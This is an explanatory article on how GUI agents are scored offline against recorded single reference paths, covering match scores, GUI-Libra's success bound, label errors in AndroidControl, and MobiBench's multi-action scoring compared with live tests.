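# Offline evaluation of interface agents when the benchmark records only one valid path

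## How an interface agent is scored against a recording

A graphical interface agent (GUI agent) is a program that carries out tasks in other software through the screen. Given an instruction such as "turn off Bluetooth" or "find a flight to Miami", it taps, types and scrolls for the user. Most current agents run on a large language model that also takes images as input. Developers have two broad ways to measure how often an agent does what its user asked. In *online evaluation*, they let the agent act in running software and check whether it completed the task. In *offline evaluation*, they show the agent stored screens and compare its answers with stored actions, without carrying out those answers in a real app.

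Offline evaluation takes few resources, and anyone with the data can repeat it. However, the benchmark usually records only one way of doing each task, the *reference path*, and counts every other action as wrong. Most software offers several routes to the same result, so an agent loses marks for taking a good one that wasn't recorded. It also scores zero for an action whether the mistake is harmless or costs the user money.

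### What the agent receives and returns

At each step the agent receives the user's instruction, a representation of the current screen and a history of earlier steps. The screen may come as a screenshot or as a text list of its elements. Developers take this list from a web page's HTML or from Android's accessibility tree, the description of the screen that the system provides to screen readers and similar tools. These lists can be long. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 1,135 elements per web page in its dataset, and 580 after cleaning. The Android agent in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) gets only the current screen as a list, plus its earlier actions in short phrases such as "click [Search]".

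The agent returns a single action, made up of an operation and any details the operation needs. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set of actions: click a point, press and hold a point, scroll in a direction, type a string, open an app, press a system button, wait, or stop. Stopping counts as an action because the agent has to decide for itself when it has finished.

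A few terms from decision theory are useful here, and *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines most of them. The *state* is the full condition of the software at a given moment, including things the screen may not show, such as the contents of a basket on another page or a standing order in the account settings. A *policy* is the rule an agent or person uses to choose an action in a given state. A random policy gives each possible action a probability. The *horizon* is the number of steps in a task, or the maximum number allowed. Recorded tasks tend to be short, averaging 5.5 steps in Li and colleagues' data and 7.3 in Deng and colleagues'.

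The *valid action set* contains all the actions that correctly advance the task from a given state. This set often contains several actions, but the benchmark can confirm only the one in the demonstration. Yang and colleagues call this problem "partial verifiability."

### Following the recording, step by step

Suppose the task is to put one box of printer paper in an online shop's basket. An annotator did it in five steps: open the shop's app, type "printer paper" in the search field, tap the paper in the results, tap "Add to basket" on the product page, and declare the task finished. The annotation tool saved the screen before each action. An evaluation script scores an agent against this recording as follows.

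1. It gives the agent the instruction, the first stored screen and an empty history.
2. It compares the agent's answer with the *reference action*, the one the annotator took at that point.
3. It notes a match or a mismatch, then loads the second stored screen and adds the annotator's first action to the history.
4. It repeats this until the recording runs out.

The script moves on to the next recorded screen regardless of the agent's answer. For example, where the recording has a search at the second step, an agent might instead open the order history to find the paper its user bought last month. The script marks that step wrong, then shows the agent the search results and a history that includes the search as if the agent had made it. Deng and colleagues score Mind2Web this way, evaluating each step separately and supplying the recorded history.

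Scoring an agent against a recording biases the result in both directions. The agent gets no credit for an alternative route that would have worked, because it can't follow that route to its end. But its mistakes don't accumulate, because the script returns it to the recorded path after every error, and it never has to notice or repair what went wrong. Li and colleagues also point out that the actions in the recorded history most likely all succeeded, whereas on a real phone a tap can fail because the screen has not finished loading.

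Giving the agent the annotator's history also measurably affects its score. Qu and colleagues tested a variant they call semi-online evaluation, which keeps the stored screens and reference actions. When the agent's answer matched the reference, they put the agent's own answer and reasoning into the history instead of the annotator's. Average scores rose for all eight models compared, by between 0.05 and 3.66 percentage points. The gain came from a history closer to the agents' own way of working, not from any improvement in the agents.

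### When an answer counts as a match

The comparison in the second step of the procedure needs a matching rule. Most rules compare the type of action first, then its details. In Qu and colleagues' version, a click must land inside the box annotators drew around the target, a scroll must go in the recorded direction, and typed text must match the recorded text exactly. *Type match* is the share of steps at which the agent chose the right kind of action. *Exact match* also requires the right details. The two scores can differ widely. On their dataset, AgentCPM-GUI-8B reached 82.8% type match but only 54.3% exact match, so at more than a quarter of the steps it chose the right kind of action but got details such as the target or text wrong.

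*Match score* is the general name for the share of recorded steps at which the agent's action matches the reference action under the benchmark's rule. *Episode success* requires a match at every step, so an agent that matches four of the five printer-paper steps has a match score of 80% and an episode success of zero.

Episode success falls quickly as tasks get longer. Li and colleagues calculate that if steps succeed or fail independently, an agent needs 99% accuracy per step to finish a five-step task 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). Their best model got 70.8% of steps right on full-task instructions in familiar apps, so on the same assumption it would finish about 18% of five-step tasks. Real steps are not independent. In Deng and colleagues' main test, the model with the highest step score got 52.0% of steps and 5.2% of whole tasks right. If its steps were independent, it would finish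 a task of average length less than 1% of the time. Presumably the successes cluster in short and easy tasks.

Matching rules also differ between benchmarks, and sometimes between two papers on the same benchmark. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) accepts a tap within 14% of the screen from the recorded tap, or in the same detected box after enlarging the box to 240% of its size. Li and colleagues require the tap to land in the target's own box but allow two substitutions: the system's back command can replace a tap on the on-screen "Back" button, and a command to open an app can replace a tap on its name. *Bel* (2026) describes a looser script, written for an agent called GUI-R1, that ignores the action's name, so a point close enough to the recorded one counts as right even if the agent was declaring the task finished. It also leaves out steps such as waiting, going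 back and stopping. In *GUI-JEPA* (2026), a table of published AndroidControl results needed a column for the kind of judge behind each number, and for some numbers the original source gave no definition. Two match scores are comparable only if they use the same rule and count the same steps, which readers can't always tell.

### From Mind2Web to HyperTrack

The one-path format took its present shape in 2023 with Mind2Web, for which paid annotators demonstrated 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. The researchers removed superfluous steps so that each task had one clean sequence. A task fails as soon as the agent does something the annotator did not, so Deng and colleagues warn of false negatives. They relaxed the rule for one easy case, a button and the text inside it, by accepting the nearest clickable element around the target and the visible elements within it. Even with this change, *ScribeAgent*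 (2024), which describes a web agent trained on records of real work, reports that the benchmark marked the agent wrong for choosing functionally identical elements and for clicking on text fields before typing instead of typing straight away.

Mind2Web's annotators could also choose a "fake" click for actions that affect other people, such as posting a comment or scheduling an appointment. The tool recorded it as an ordinary click but did not carry it out. This protected the websites, but it also means that the recording has no later screen showing the click's effect.

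Android in the Wild followed a month later with 715,142 recorded episodes. Its largest portion has 625,542 episodes for only 306 instructions, or about 2,000 recordings of each. These recordings hold a lot of evidence about the different ways people do the same task, but the scoring compares each answer only with the single episode the screen came from. Rawles and colleagues also had people judge a small sample of live runs, and the success rate was typically higher than the share of episodes with every step matched. To explain the gap, they give the example of an app's own back button and the system's back button, which do much the same thing but sit in different places, so the distance rule treats them as different actions.

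Li and colleagues released the AndroidControl dataset in 2024, with 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps. One of its example episodes, which resembles the printer-paper task, is to search Amazon for a brand of basmati rice and add 5 kg of it to the cart. The researchers described the failure to reward alternative routes as an already known issue.

Scoring agents step by step against a recorded path is still the standard way to test them. HyperTrack (Qu et al., 2026) contains 16,080 tasks from 674 Chinese apps and uses this method for its main evaluation. Its accompanying toolkit does the same for four older datasets, including AndroidControl, and supports more than 30 models. In October 2026, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* again reported type and step accuracy on AndroidControl, with each step judged independently. The objection that a task can have more than one valid path is now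 equally standard, and *APPSim-Bench* (2026) calls it the "multi-path problem".

### Letting the agent act

Online evaluation avoids the problem by accepting any route that leads to the right result. The agent works in a live app, sees the real result of each action and continues until it stops or reaches the step limit. A checker then inspects the final state, or sometimes a few screens along the way.

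An agent running on a live device can also take a detour and still complete the task. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, ran eleven models on physical Android phones with a limit of 15 actions per task and compared each run with a map of the app that included alternative valid routes. Of the successful runs, 51.24% contained a deviation from those routes or a loop. An agent that made the same moves would have failed every one of those episodes if it had been scored against a recording.

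Testing an agent on a live device takes a lot of practical work, which Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues describe in *UINavBench* for 116 tasks on real iPhones. An agent can delete a note about concerts only if the note exists, so someone has to create it before each run. Afterwards someone has to undo whatever the agent changed, including changes that other people can see, such as following a podcast. The team left out tasks that need a payment. They worried even about playing songs, because a large enough test would push up a track's apparent popularity. This work helps explain why developers still use recordings, at least for everyday comparisons between models.

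### Four actions on one screen

The fourth recorded screen in the printer-paper task is the product page, where the reference action is "Add to basket". Suppose the page also has a "Subscribe" button directly underneath and, at the bottom, a strip of the customer's past orders with "Buy again" next to the same box of paper. Like "Add to basket", "Subscribe" puts one box in the basket, but it also starts monthly deliveries. The table shows how four possible answers are scored under three methods.

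| Agent's action | What it does | Tap must hit the target's box | Tap within 14% of the screen | Check of the final basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add to basket" | One box in the basket | Right | Right | Pass |
| "Buy again" | One box in the basket | Wrong | Wrong | Pass |
| Scroll past the item | Nothing lasting | Wrong | Wrong | Pass, if the agent scrolls back and adds the paper |
| "Subscribe" | One box in the basket, plus monthly deliveries | Wrong | Right | Pass |

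The valid action set here consists of "Add to basket" and "Buy again". Both recording-based rules reject "Buy again". Most critics of one-path benchmarks are concerned with this fault, *rejecting good actions*, which makes an agent look worse than it is.

*Failing to detect bad actions* is a different fault that gets less attention. The strict box rule gives "Subscribe" a zero, but it also gives "Buy again" and the harmless scroll a zero. Three agents that differ only in this step all get a match score of 80% and a failed episode, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one signed up for monthly paper deliveries. The 14% rule is worse. On a phone screen 2,400 pixels tall, 14% of the height is 336 pixels, easily enough to include the button below, so the agent that subscribes gets 100% and a successful episode.

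An action like this is an *unsafe equivalent*, meaning that it has a harmful side effect but is scored the same as an accepted action. Whether an action is an unsafe equivalent depends on the scoring rule as well as the action. "Subscribe" is one under the 14% rule but not under the box rule. It is also one under a live test that checks only the basket, and Agrawal and colleagues give adding a product to the basket as a task whose success can be judged from the last screen.

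Fixing one fault may therefore make the other worse. An evaluator who accepts any action that leaves one box of paper in the basket will rightly accept "Buy again" but wrongly accept "Subscribe". The same example casts some doubt on how Rawles and colleagues interpret their metric. They treat the share of fully matched episodes as a lower bound on true success, which is correct if the only error is rejecting good actions. If the rule can also accept bad actions, the score may be too high or too low.

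## What a one-answer score says about task success: the GUI-Libra analysis

A developer looking at a match score usually wants to know how often the agent would finish the task on a real phone. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues worked out what the match score implies about that success rate. The question mattered to them because they were training GUI-Libra, a family of small open agents, with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, and they mainly rewarded answers that matched a recorded action. If matching is a poor guide to success, this kind of training can make an agent worse.

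GUI-Libra derives a lower bound on the success rate. Two quantities in the bound can't be measured from a benchmark with one answer per step, so it is more useful for explaining how match scores go wrong than for predicting success.

### Reliable matches and ambiguous mismatches

Yang and colleagues give an action a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded action and 0 if it doesn't. They call this reward *partially verifiable* if a 1 guarantees that the action belongs to the valid action set, but an action that scores 0 may be valid or invalid. The zeros for "Buy again" and "Subscribe" in the printer-paper task are ambiguous in this way.

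### The bound and its proof

The bound uses four quantities:

- M is the match score, the probability that the agent chooses the reference action, averaged over the recorded states.
- η (eta) is the *unseen valid mass*, the probability that the agent chooses a valid action other than the reference action, averaged over the same states. For an agent that always gives the same answer to the same screen, this is the share of recorded steps at which it picks a good action that the annotator didn't.
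- C is the *state-mismatch factor*. For each state, divide the probability that the agent is there at a given step of a live run by the state's share of the recordings. C is the largest of these ratios.
- H is the horizon.

The theorem then reads:

success rate ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

The bracket is the probability of an invalid action on a recorded screen. The proof has four steps.

1. Assume that every failed run contains at least one invalid action. The chance of failure is then no larger than the chance of an invalid action somewhere in the run.
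2. That chance is no larger than the sum of the chances at each of the H steps.
3. The chance at each step is an average over the states the agent actually reaches. It is at most C times the average over the recorded states.
4. On the recorded states, the agent acts validly with probability M + η and invalidly with probability 1 − M − η. Multiplying by C and adding up H steps gives the largest possible failure rate.

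Two agents could both have a match score of 62% on an eight-step task with C = 1.5 but differ in η. If η is 0.30, the agent acts invalidly on 8% of recorded screens, and its guaranteed success rate is 1 − 8 × 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. If η is 0.20, the agent acts invalidly on 18% of them, and the formula gives −1.16, which guarantees nothing because a success rate can't be negative.

Even the better guarantee is only 4%, because the proof makes worst-case assumptions throughout. For a more typical estimate, suppose that live errors are independent and occur at 1.5 times the recorded rate, and that any error makes the task fail. The first agent then completes 0.88⁸ ≈ 36% of its tasks and the second 0.73⁸ ≈ 8%, so two agents with the same match score could differ more than fourfold in success rate.

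The value of 1.5 for C is also optimistic. A state in this theory includes the history, so a first screen counts as a different state from the same screen seen later. Every live run starts on a first screen, but only one state in eight is a first screen in a set of eight-step recordings. Under the published definition, C is therefore at least 8 even for an agent that behaves exactly like the annotators, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the agent takes an invalid action on fewer than 1 in 64 recorded screens. An easy fix is to define C by comparing the recordings with the average over a whole run instead of with each step separately. The proof still works, C falls to 1 for the annotator-like agent, and 1.5 becomes reasonable.

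### A higher match score with less success

Yang and colleagues give an example with one decision and three possible actions: the reference action, a valid alternative and an invalid action. The table applies their numbers to the product page.

| | "Add to basket" (reference) | "Buy again" (valid) | "Subscribe" (invalid) | Match score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
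| Second agent | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The second agent has twice the match score but succeeds far less often. A third agent, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, would have the same match score as the second and the same success rate as the first. The example has only one step and no drift from the recorded state, so the match score fails to track success only because η differs between the agents.

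A large η is a problem only because η varies and the evaluator can't observe it. If all agents had the same η, ranking them by match score would also rank them by how often they act validly on recorded screens. Benchmarks that accept several actions at each step reveal part of η, while a one-answer benchmark uses only the probability of the single logged action, as the simplest weighted estimators in recommender evaluation do. Yang and colleagues also worry that training on matches rewards agents for copying the annotator's habits, and that agents may lose the alternative routes they would need to recover from a mistake.

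### When the agent leaves the recorded states

The theorem applies only if every state the agent can reach in a live run also occurs in the recordings. With one recording per task, this is almost never true. An agent that taps "Buy again" has a history that no annotator had, so on a strict reading it has already left the recorded states, even though it gets credit for that tap through η.

A looser definition of a state helps a little. If two histories count as the same state whenever they leave the software in the same condition, "Buy again" leads to a basket that the recording contains. But an agent that opens the order history at the second step still reaches a screen the recording lacks, and even a high match score gives no information about how it behaves there. Mistakes have the same effect, since an early wrong tap can take the agent to screens it has never learned to handle.

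### Failing without an invalid action

The first step of the proof assumes that a run fails only if the agent takes an invalid action. Whether this is true depends on what "valid" means. If an action is valid as long as the task can still be finished afterwards, an agent can fail without taking an invalid action, by opening and closing the same menu until its steps run out.

Loops like this count as failures in AndroidWorld, the set of live Android tasks that Yang and colleagues used for their online tests. *AnchorGUI* (2026) explains that an AndroidWorld run fails if the agent runs out of steps or stops too early. Stopping too early fits the assumption, because declaring an unfinished task finished is an invalid action, but running out of steps may not fit it. Yang and colleagues allowed 20 steps and required the agent both to leave the phone in the right state and to declare the task finished.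 An agent that needs all 20 steps to do the task has none left to declare it finished, so it fails even if every action was valid.

One way to make the assumption hold is to count an action as valid only if the agent can still finish within the remaining steps. The same tap may then be valid at step 3 and invalid at step 19, so an annotator couldn't judge its validity from the screen alone.

Recoverable mistakes cause an error in the other direction. An agent that opens the wrong menu and goes back can still succeed, but the proof treats the run as a possible failure, so the bound is more pessimistic but still true. Some live tests are just as strict. In Rawles and colleagues' tests, human judges failed an episode if any single action was incorrect.

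### Wrong labels in AndroidControl

The definition of a partially verifiable reward also requires the reference action to be valid, but Yang and colleagues report errors in the action type or coordinates at roughly 20% of steps in AndroidControl.

They could check this because AndroidControl has high-level instructions, which describe a whole task, and low-level ones, which describe a single step. *AMEX* (2024), a paper on another Android dataset, gives "Change my profile name to Unknown111" as a high-level instruction and clicking the profile element at the bottom right as a low-level one. Yang and colleagues had a vision-language model compare the recorded action in each of 500 sampled steps with the step's low-level instruction. The 398 steps that passed became AndroidControl-v2, the cleaned test set used for their offline scores. Since a model did the checking, the 20% figure is best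 treated as an estimate.

In a separate audit, *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) describe a higher share of the benchmark, about 30%, as flawed, counting unclear instructions and steps with several valid actions as well as wrong labels. In one example, an art app already shows the search results for literature, and the recorded action is a left swipe that does nothing for the task. They selected the samples that three strong agents had all failed, had a language model diagnose each one and propose a correction, and had people review a large random sample of the corrections. They report wrong labels in 37.63% of samples, unclear tasks in 24.13% and several valid actions in 8.12%. The paper presents these as shares of all samples, but they add up to about 70%, not 30%, so they are more likely to be shares of the samples under review.

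On the harder, high-level half of the benchmark, the changes raised the score of one large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, from 61.2% to 76.5%. Looser click matching, which accepts any point inside the target's box, accounts for 10.5 points of the gain, and the corrected labels and instructions account for the other 4.8. The selection method also favours the agents, because a sample with a wrong label was never reviewed if any of the three agents matched that label. The audit could therefore remove undeserved failures but not undeserved matches.

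A label error that causes an undeserved failure only makes the match score too low, but one that causes an undeserved match raises M even though the action was invalid. The bracket then understates how often the agent goes wrong, and the guaranteed success rate can be too high. The same thing happens when a loose matching rule accepts an unsafe action. This problem is especially likely with agents trained on AndroidControl, since they may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

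### Checkpoints from the same training runs

To test their theory, Yang and colleagues trained agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, each with and without a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, which grows as the agent's action probabilities move further from those of the starting model. They saved copies of each model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. They then compared each checkpoint's score on AndroidControl's high-level instructions with its success rate on AndroidWorld.

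| Checkpoints | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without the penalty | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Training rewards rose similarly in both groups. Without the penalty, however, performance fell on both the offline and online tests while the training reward was still rising.

The theory explains why penalizing drift from the starting model should help, but it doesn't predict by how much. The starting model has learned to imitate the annotators, so an agent that stays close to it mostly visits recorded states and mostly chooses reference actions. This limits both C and η. GUI-Libra proves a bound for each, but the one for C is far too loose to use. It contains the term H√(2ε)/ρ, where H is the number of steps, ε is the permitted drift and ρ is the rarest state's share of the recordings. AndroidControl has about 84,000 recorded steps.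 If its rarest state occurs once, a drift of only 0.01 over eight steps allows C to grow by about 95,000.

The experiment is also small. The reported p-values imply about 14 checkpoints in each group. Even if these were independent, a gap as large as the one between the correlations of 0.89 and 0.63 would arise by chance about one time in nine, and successive checkpoints from one run are not independent. Mixing two model sizes may also inflate both correlations, because a trend would appear if the larger model simply did better on both tests.

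A further experiment also supports the theory. The researchers trained agents only to locate a described element on a screen, a one-step task that usually has one right answer, so H is 1 and η is close to zero. Scores on two benchmarks of this skill rose together during training, and their correlation was higher without the penalty (about 0.98) than with it. The penalty seems to matter for predictability only when tasks have many steps and many valid actions. Both benchmarks are offline, though, so this result is not evidence about live runs.

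The penalty makes scores more predictive by keeping the agents similar to the annotators. It doesn't make the benchmark any better at scoring an agent that works differently. A correlation between checkpoints of one model is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark can compare models from different developers, which is what most readers of a results table want to do.

### Different models with similar scores

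Across the 13 single-model agents for which Yang and colleagues give both scores, AndroidControl-v2 and AndroidWorld scores correlate at about 0.87. The match score separates weak agents from strong ones, but it is much less reliable for agents whose scores are close.

Two other groups found a weaker relationship. In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared scores on AndroidControl's high-level instructions with AndroidWorld success and found an R² of 0.47, so the offline score accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in success. Qu and colleagues found an R² of 0.48 for six models on their own recordings. The table shows pairs of agents with similar offline scores, taken from the three papers.

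| Source | Agent | Offline match (%) | AndroidWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5 | 7.8 |
| | Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.3 | 27.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| | GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0 | 42.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2 | 16.4 |
| | UI-S1-7B | 68.2 | 34.0 |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7 | 13.0 |
| | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 52.0 |

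In the first pair, the offline difference is 11 of 398 steps, which could be due to chance. Online, the two agents finished 9 and 31 of 115 tasks. The second pair compares a single model with a two-model system, in which GPT-4o describes an element and UGround finds its position on the screen. In the last pair, the agent with the higher match score finished a quarter as many tasks as the other.

Not all of these gaps come from the one-answer format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 7.8% on AndroidWorld in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but Lu and colleagues list it at 22.0%, and at 14.9% with their own prompt. Prompts, step limits and the rule for declaring a task finished can evidently change the online score by as much as the gap between two models. Comparisons of both online and offline scores are safest within one paper.

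Similar gaps appear between versions of a single model. Yang and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model to imitate recordings in three ways. Ordinary training on examples with written reasoning gave 45.7% offline and 5.2% online. Adding examples without the reasoning gave 45.5% and 11.3%. Adding those examples and also weighting the action more heavily gave 44.5% and 13.0%. A developer who chose by offline match score would have picked the version with the lowest online score.

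A small drop in offline accuracy can also accompany a larger drop in task success. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) tests a system in which one model proposes several actions and another picks one. Removing one part of the second model's training reduced how often it picked the reference action on AndroidControl from 91.1% to 89.0%, on steps where that action was among the proposals. The system's success rate on AndroidWorld fell by 6.0 points. An agent makes many such choices in a live task, so small losses in accuracy can add up.

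Lu and colleagues propose a different way to score agents on the same recordings. Their method uses the agent's own history, like the semi-online evaluation of Qu and colleagues, and ends the episode at the first mismatch. This raised R² from 0.47 to 0.934. For Qu and colleagues, semi-online scoring improved the fit much less, to 0.62 for matched steps and 0.54 for progress through the task. That comparison included only six models, so either result could be the unusual one. The benefit presumably comes from testing the agent in conditions closer to live use, since both methods still accept only one action per step. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, an agent that taps "Buy again" also cannot score on the rest of the task.

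## Accepting several actions at each step: MobiBench and AgentNetBench

The most direct way to credit "Buy again" is to list it as a second correct answer. Several benchmarks now do this by having people label the other valid actions on each recorded screen. The labels reveal part of η, the valid choices that Yang and colleagues showed a one-answer benchmark can't confirm. The screens those choices lead to are still missing, so the benchmark has to return the agent to the recorded path after each step.

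MobiBench, a set of Android tasks, offers the best evidence on how well accepting several actions at each step works, because it compares the resulting scores with one-path scoring, live runs and human judgement on the same tasks.

### How annotators built the lists

In *Modular and Multi-Path-Aware Offline Benchmarking for Mobile GUI Agents*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) took most of their tasks and recorded paths from three existing Android datasets and made similar recordings for tasks from AndroidWorld. They kept one recorded path for each task, the *default path*, and then added alternatives in three stages.

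1. Two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed actions that might advance the task from each screen.
2. Annotators removed wrong or redundant proposals and added valid actions that the models had missed.
3. Three annotators checked each list independently, and a majority vote decided which actions stayed.

The 27 annotators were not experts. Pilot studies had shown that non-experts are more reliable when they correct a list of proposals than when they produce everything themselves.

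The finished benchmark has 508 tasks in 66 apps, with 4,173 screens and 12,339 accepted actions, an average of 2.95 per step. The average ranges from 2.38 for the AndroidWorld tasks to 3.38 for those from a dataset called Meta-GUI. Busier screens tend to have more accepted actions. These averages probably overstate how much choice phone users have in general, because the team deliberately included tasks with several routes.

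Many of the alternatives are also small variations. The prompt instructs the two models to consider tapping a field whenever they propose typing into it. This addresses the complaint in *ScribeAgent* about agents that tap a text field before typing, but the added action is still part of the same route.

A valid action that is missing from the list still scores zero. Because language models drafted the lists, they may include the actions of an agent built on a similar model more often than those of an agent that acts unusually. The prompt given to these models also doesn't mention side effects, so nothing in it would lead them to leave out "Subscribe".

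### Returning to the default path

When an agent's answer matches any action on the list, MobiBench marks the step correct and shows the next screen of the default path. It also rewrites the history as if the agent had taken the default action. If the answer isn't on the list, the agent fails the task.

Suppose the second step of the printer-paper task accepts both a search and a tap on the order history. An agent that taps the order history is marked correct, but the next step shows it the search results and an action history that includes a search for "printer paper". The agent never has to find last month's paper among the user's old orders. Ordinary one-path scoring also uses the recorded action history, but there it replaces only actions that were already marked wrong, while in MobiBench it can also replace an action that the benchmark has just accepted.

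This design is meant to limit the amount of recording. Letting an agent continue along an alternative route requires recording the screens on that route, and those screens have alternatives of their own. Im and colleagues recorded 991 pages for the AndroidWorld tasks and estimate that covering every valid path would have taken about 6,533, or about 62 pages per task instead of 9. If no two routes met, nine steps with 2.38 choices each would lead to thousands of pages per task, so they presumably accounted for many routes rejoining.

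AndroidWorld instead needs programmers who know how each app stores its data. Its checkers for 116 tasks take up 17,458 lines of code, about 150 per task, and running the tests takes about five times as long as offline evaluation. But the comparison leaves out MobiBench's labelling work. Its 991 pages have roughly 2,400 accepted actions, and annotators had to judge each of these as well as the proposals they rejected. Im and colleagues consider navigating through pages the main source of fatigue for annotators, so MobiBench probably does save them effort, but less than the page counts suggest.

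### When the alternative route is harder

Im and colleagues justify the design by arguing that choosing a valid action at every step is effectively the same as following a correct path. This is true if the agent would have done equally well on the screens it skipped. A simple model shows what happens otherwise.

Take a single step at which the agent chooses the default action with probability p and another valid action with probability q. Its chance of finishing the task is S after the default action and R after the alternative. An invalid action fails the task, and the recorded screens behave like the live app. Then:

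- the true success rate is pS + qR;
- one-path scoring gives pS, which is too low by qR;
- multi-action scoring gives (p + q)S, which is too high by q(S − R) if the alternative route is harder.

Multi-action scoring is therefore closer to the true success rate only if R is more than half of S. Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.4 and S is 0.8. One-path scoring then gives 40% and multi-action scoring gives 72%, whatever R is. If R is 0.6, the true rate is 64%, so multi-action scoring is closer. If R is 0.2, the true rate is 48%, and one-path scoring is closer.

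For an agent that taps a text field before typing, R is almost equal to S, and accepting both actions corrects the score at little risk. The order history is riskier because the paper may be dozens of orders down, and a long search could use up the agent's steps in a live test.

Rewriting the history may also favour some agent designs over others. Im and colleagues compared ways of telling the agent what it had done so far, and found that summaries written after each action raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-4.1 from 32.68% to 42.72%. In MobiBench, these summaries always describe a correct default action. On a real phone, some would describe a tap that did nothing or a longer route, so the benefit could differ.

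### The 66% chance of losing a mark

Im and colleagues say that one-path datasets have up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. The figure is 1 − 1/2.95, the chance of missing the default action when choosing uniformly at random from 2.95 valid actions.

An agent that chose this way would usually lose fewer marks than that, because the number of valid actions varies between steps. If half the steps had one valid action and the other half had 4.9, the average would still be 2.95, but the agent would lose a mark for a valid choice at only 40% of steps. The loss could also exceed 66%, because an agent that always preferred a valid action other than the recorded one would lose the mark at every step with more than one valid action.

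Real agents choose the default action far more often than random choice would. In its best configuration, the GPT-4.1 agent completed 217 of the 508 tasks when any listed action counted, and 139 when only the default action did. It therefore took the default action at every step in 64% of its successful episodes. An agent choosing at random among 2.95 actions per step would do so in about one in 7,000 episodes of average length. The 64% share corresponds to deviating from the default at about 5% of steps, or about 9% if the successful episodes averaged only five steps.

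Even rare deviations can distort comparisons between agents, since each one costs a whole episode:

| Model | Success, default action only | Success, any listed action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.36% | 42.72% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.03% | 32.68% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 4.33 | 10.04 |

The larger model used valid alternatives in more of its successful episodes, so one-path scoring hid more than half of its lead. The GUI-Libra analysis predicts this distortion when η differs between agents. However, some of the extra lead could come from alternative routes that the model would not have finished.

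### Four scores for one agent

To check MobiBench against live performance, Im and colleagues tested M3A, an existing agent, running on GPT-4.1, on the AndroidWorld tasks. They scored its actions on recorded screens by one-path and multi-action matching, and its live runs by AndroidWorld's checkers and three human judges. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Average elements per screen | Tasks | One path | Several actions | Live checker | Human judges |
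|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 ("simple") | 43 | 20.93% | 41.86% | 44.57% | 46.51% |
| 26–40 ("moderate") | 46 | 6.5% | 21.73% | 23.18% | 24.39% |
| Over 40 ("complex") | 16 | 29.16% | 47.91% | 14.58% | 17.36% |
| All tasks | 105 | 16.18% | 33.97% | 30.63% | 32.27% |

The paper gives the number of moderate tasks as 36 in one place and 46 in another, but only 46 reproduces the overall scores.

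Across all tasks, one-path scoring gave about half the success rate that the human judges did, while multi-action scoring came within two percentage points of theirs. Im and colleagues report 94.72% agreement with human evaluators for multi-action scoring. They define agreement only as how closely a method's results align with human evaluations, but one formula reproduces their figures to within 0.02 percentage points. It is 1 minus the method's relative error, which is the difference between its overall success rate and the human rate, divided by the human rate. For multi-action scoring, this gives 1 − 1.70/32.27 = 94.73%. It gives 94.92% for the live checker and 50.14% for one-path scoring, where the paper reports 94.90% and 50.15%.

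This kind of agreement doesn't require the two methods to pass the same tasks. If judges passed 32 out of 100 tasks and the benchmark passed 34 different ones, the formula would still give about 94%, although the two would agree only on the 34 tasks that neither passed. The judges' 93.01% agreement with each other presumably counts matching verdicts on individual runs, so the two percentages are probably not comparable.

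The breakdown by screen complexity shows that errors did cancel. Multi-action scoring passed about two fewer tasks than the judges did in the simple group and one fewer in the moderate group, but nearly five more in the complex group. The formula gives 90%, 89% and −76% when applied to each group separately. The close overall match therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and on a benchmark with a larger share of complex screens, the multi-action score could have been far above the human figure.

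Even so, multi-action scoring was no worse than one-path scoring overall. Its scores were much closer to the judges' on the simple and moderate tasks, which make up 85% of the set. They were also closer on tasks with at least 12 steps, where one-path scoring found no successes, multi-action scoring gave 19.54%, and the judges gave 24.52%. The breakdown by length is less reliable, however, because the judges' scores in it average about 30%, not the reported 32.27%.

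As with one-path scoring, two biases probably affect scores in opposite directions. The return to the default path makes tasks easier, but Im and colleagues acknowledge that MobiBench gives no credit for recovering from a mistake. *UItron* (2025), a report on another interface agent, suggests that the chance to recover helps explain its online results. The balance between these biases will differ between agents, so a close match for M3A doesn't guarantee one for an agent that is better at correcting itself.

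### The complex tasks

Both offline methods scored above the human judges in the complex group. "Complex" here means that the screens have more than 40 elements on average, not that the tasks are necessarily long.

Im and colleagues attribute the multi-action result to the return to the default path. Crowded screens offer more valid actions, and annotators tend to choose short, direct routes. An agent running live may take a longer route and fail, whereas MobiBench puts the agent back on the short route after every step. In terms of the model above, q is large and R is well below S.

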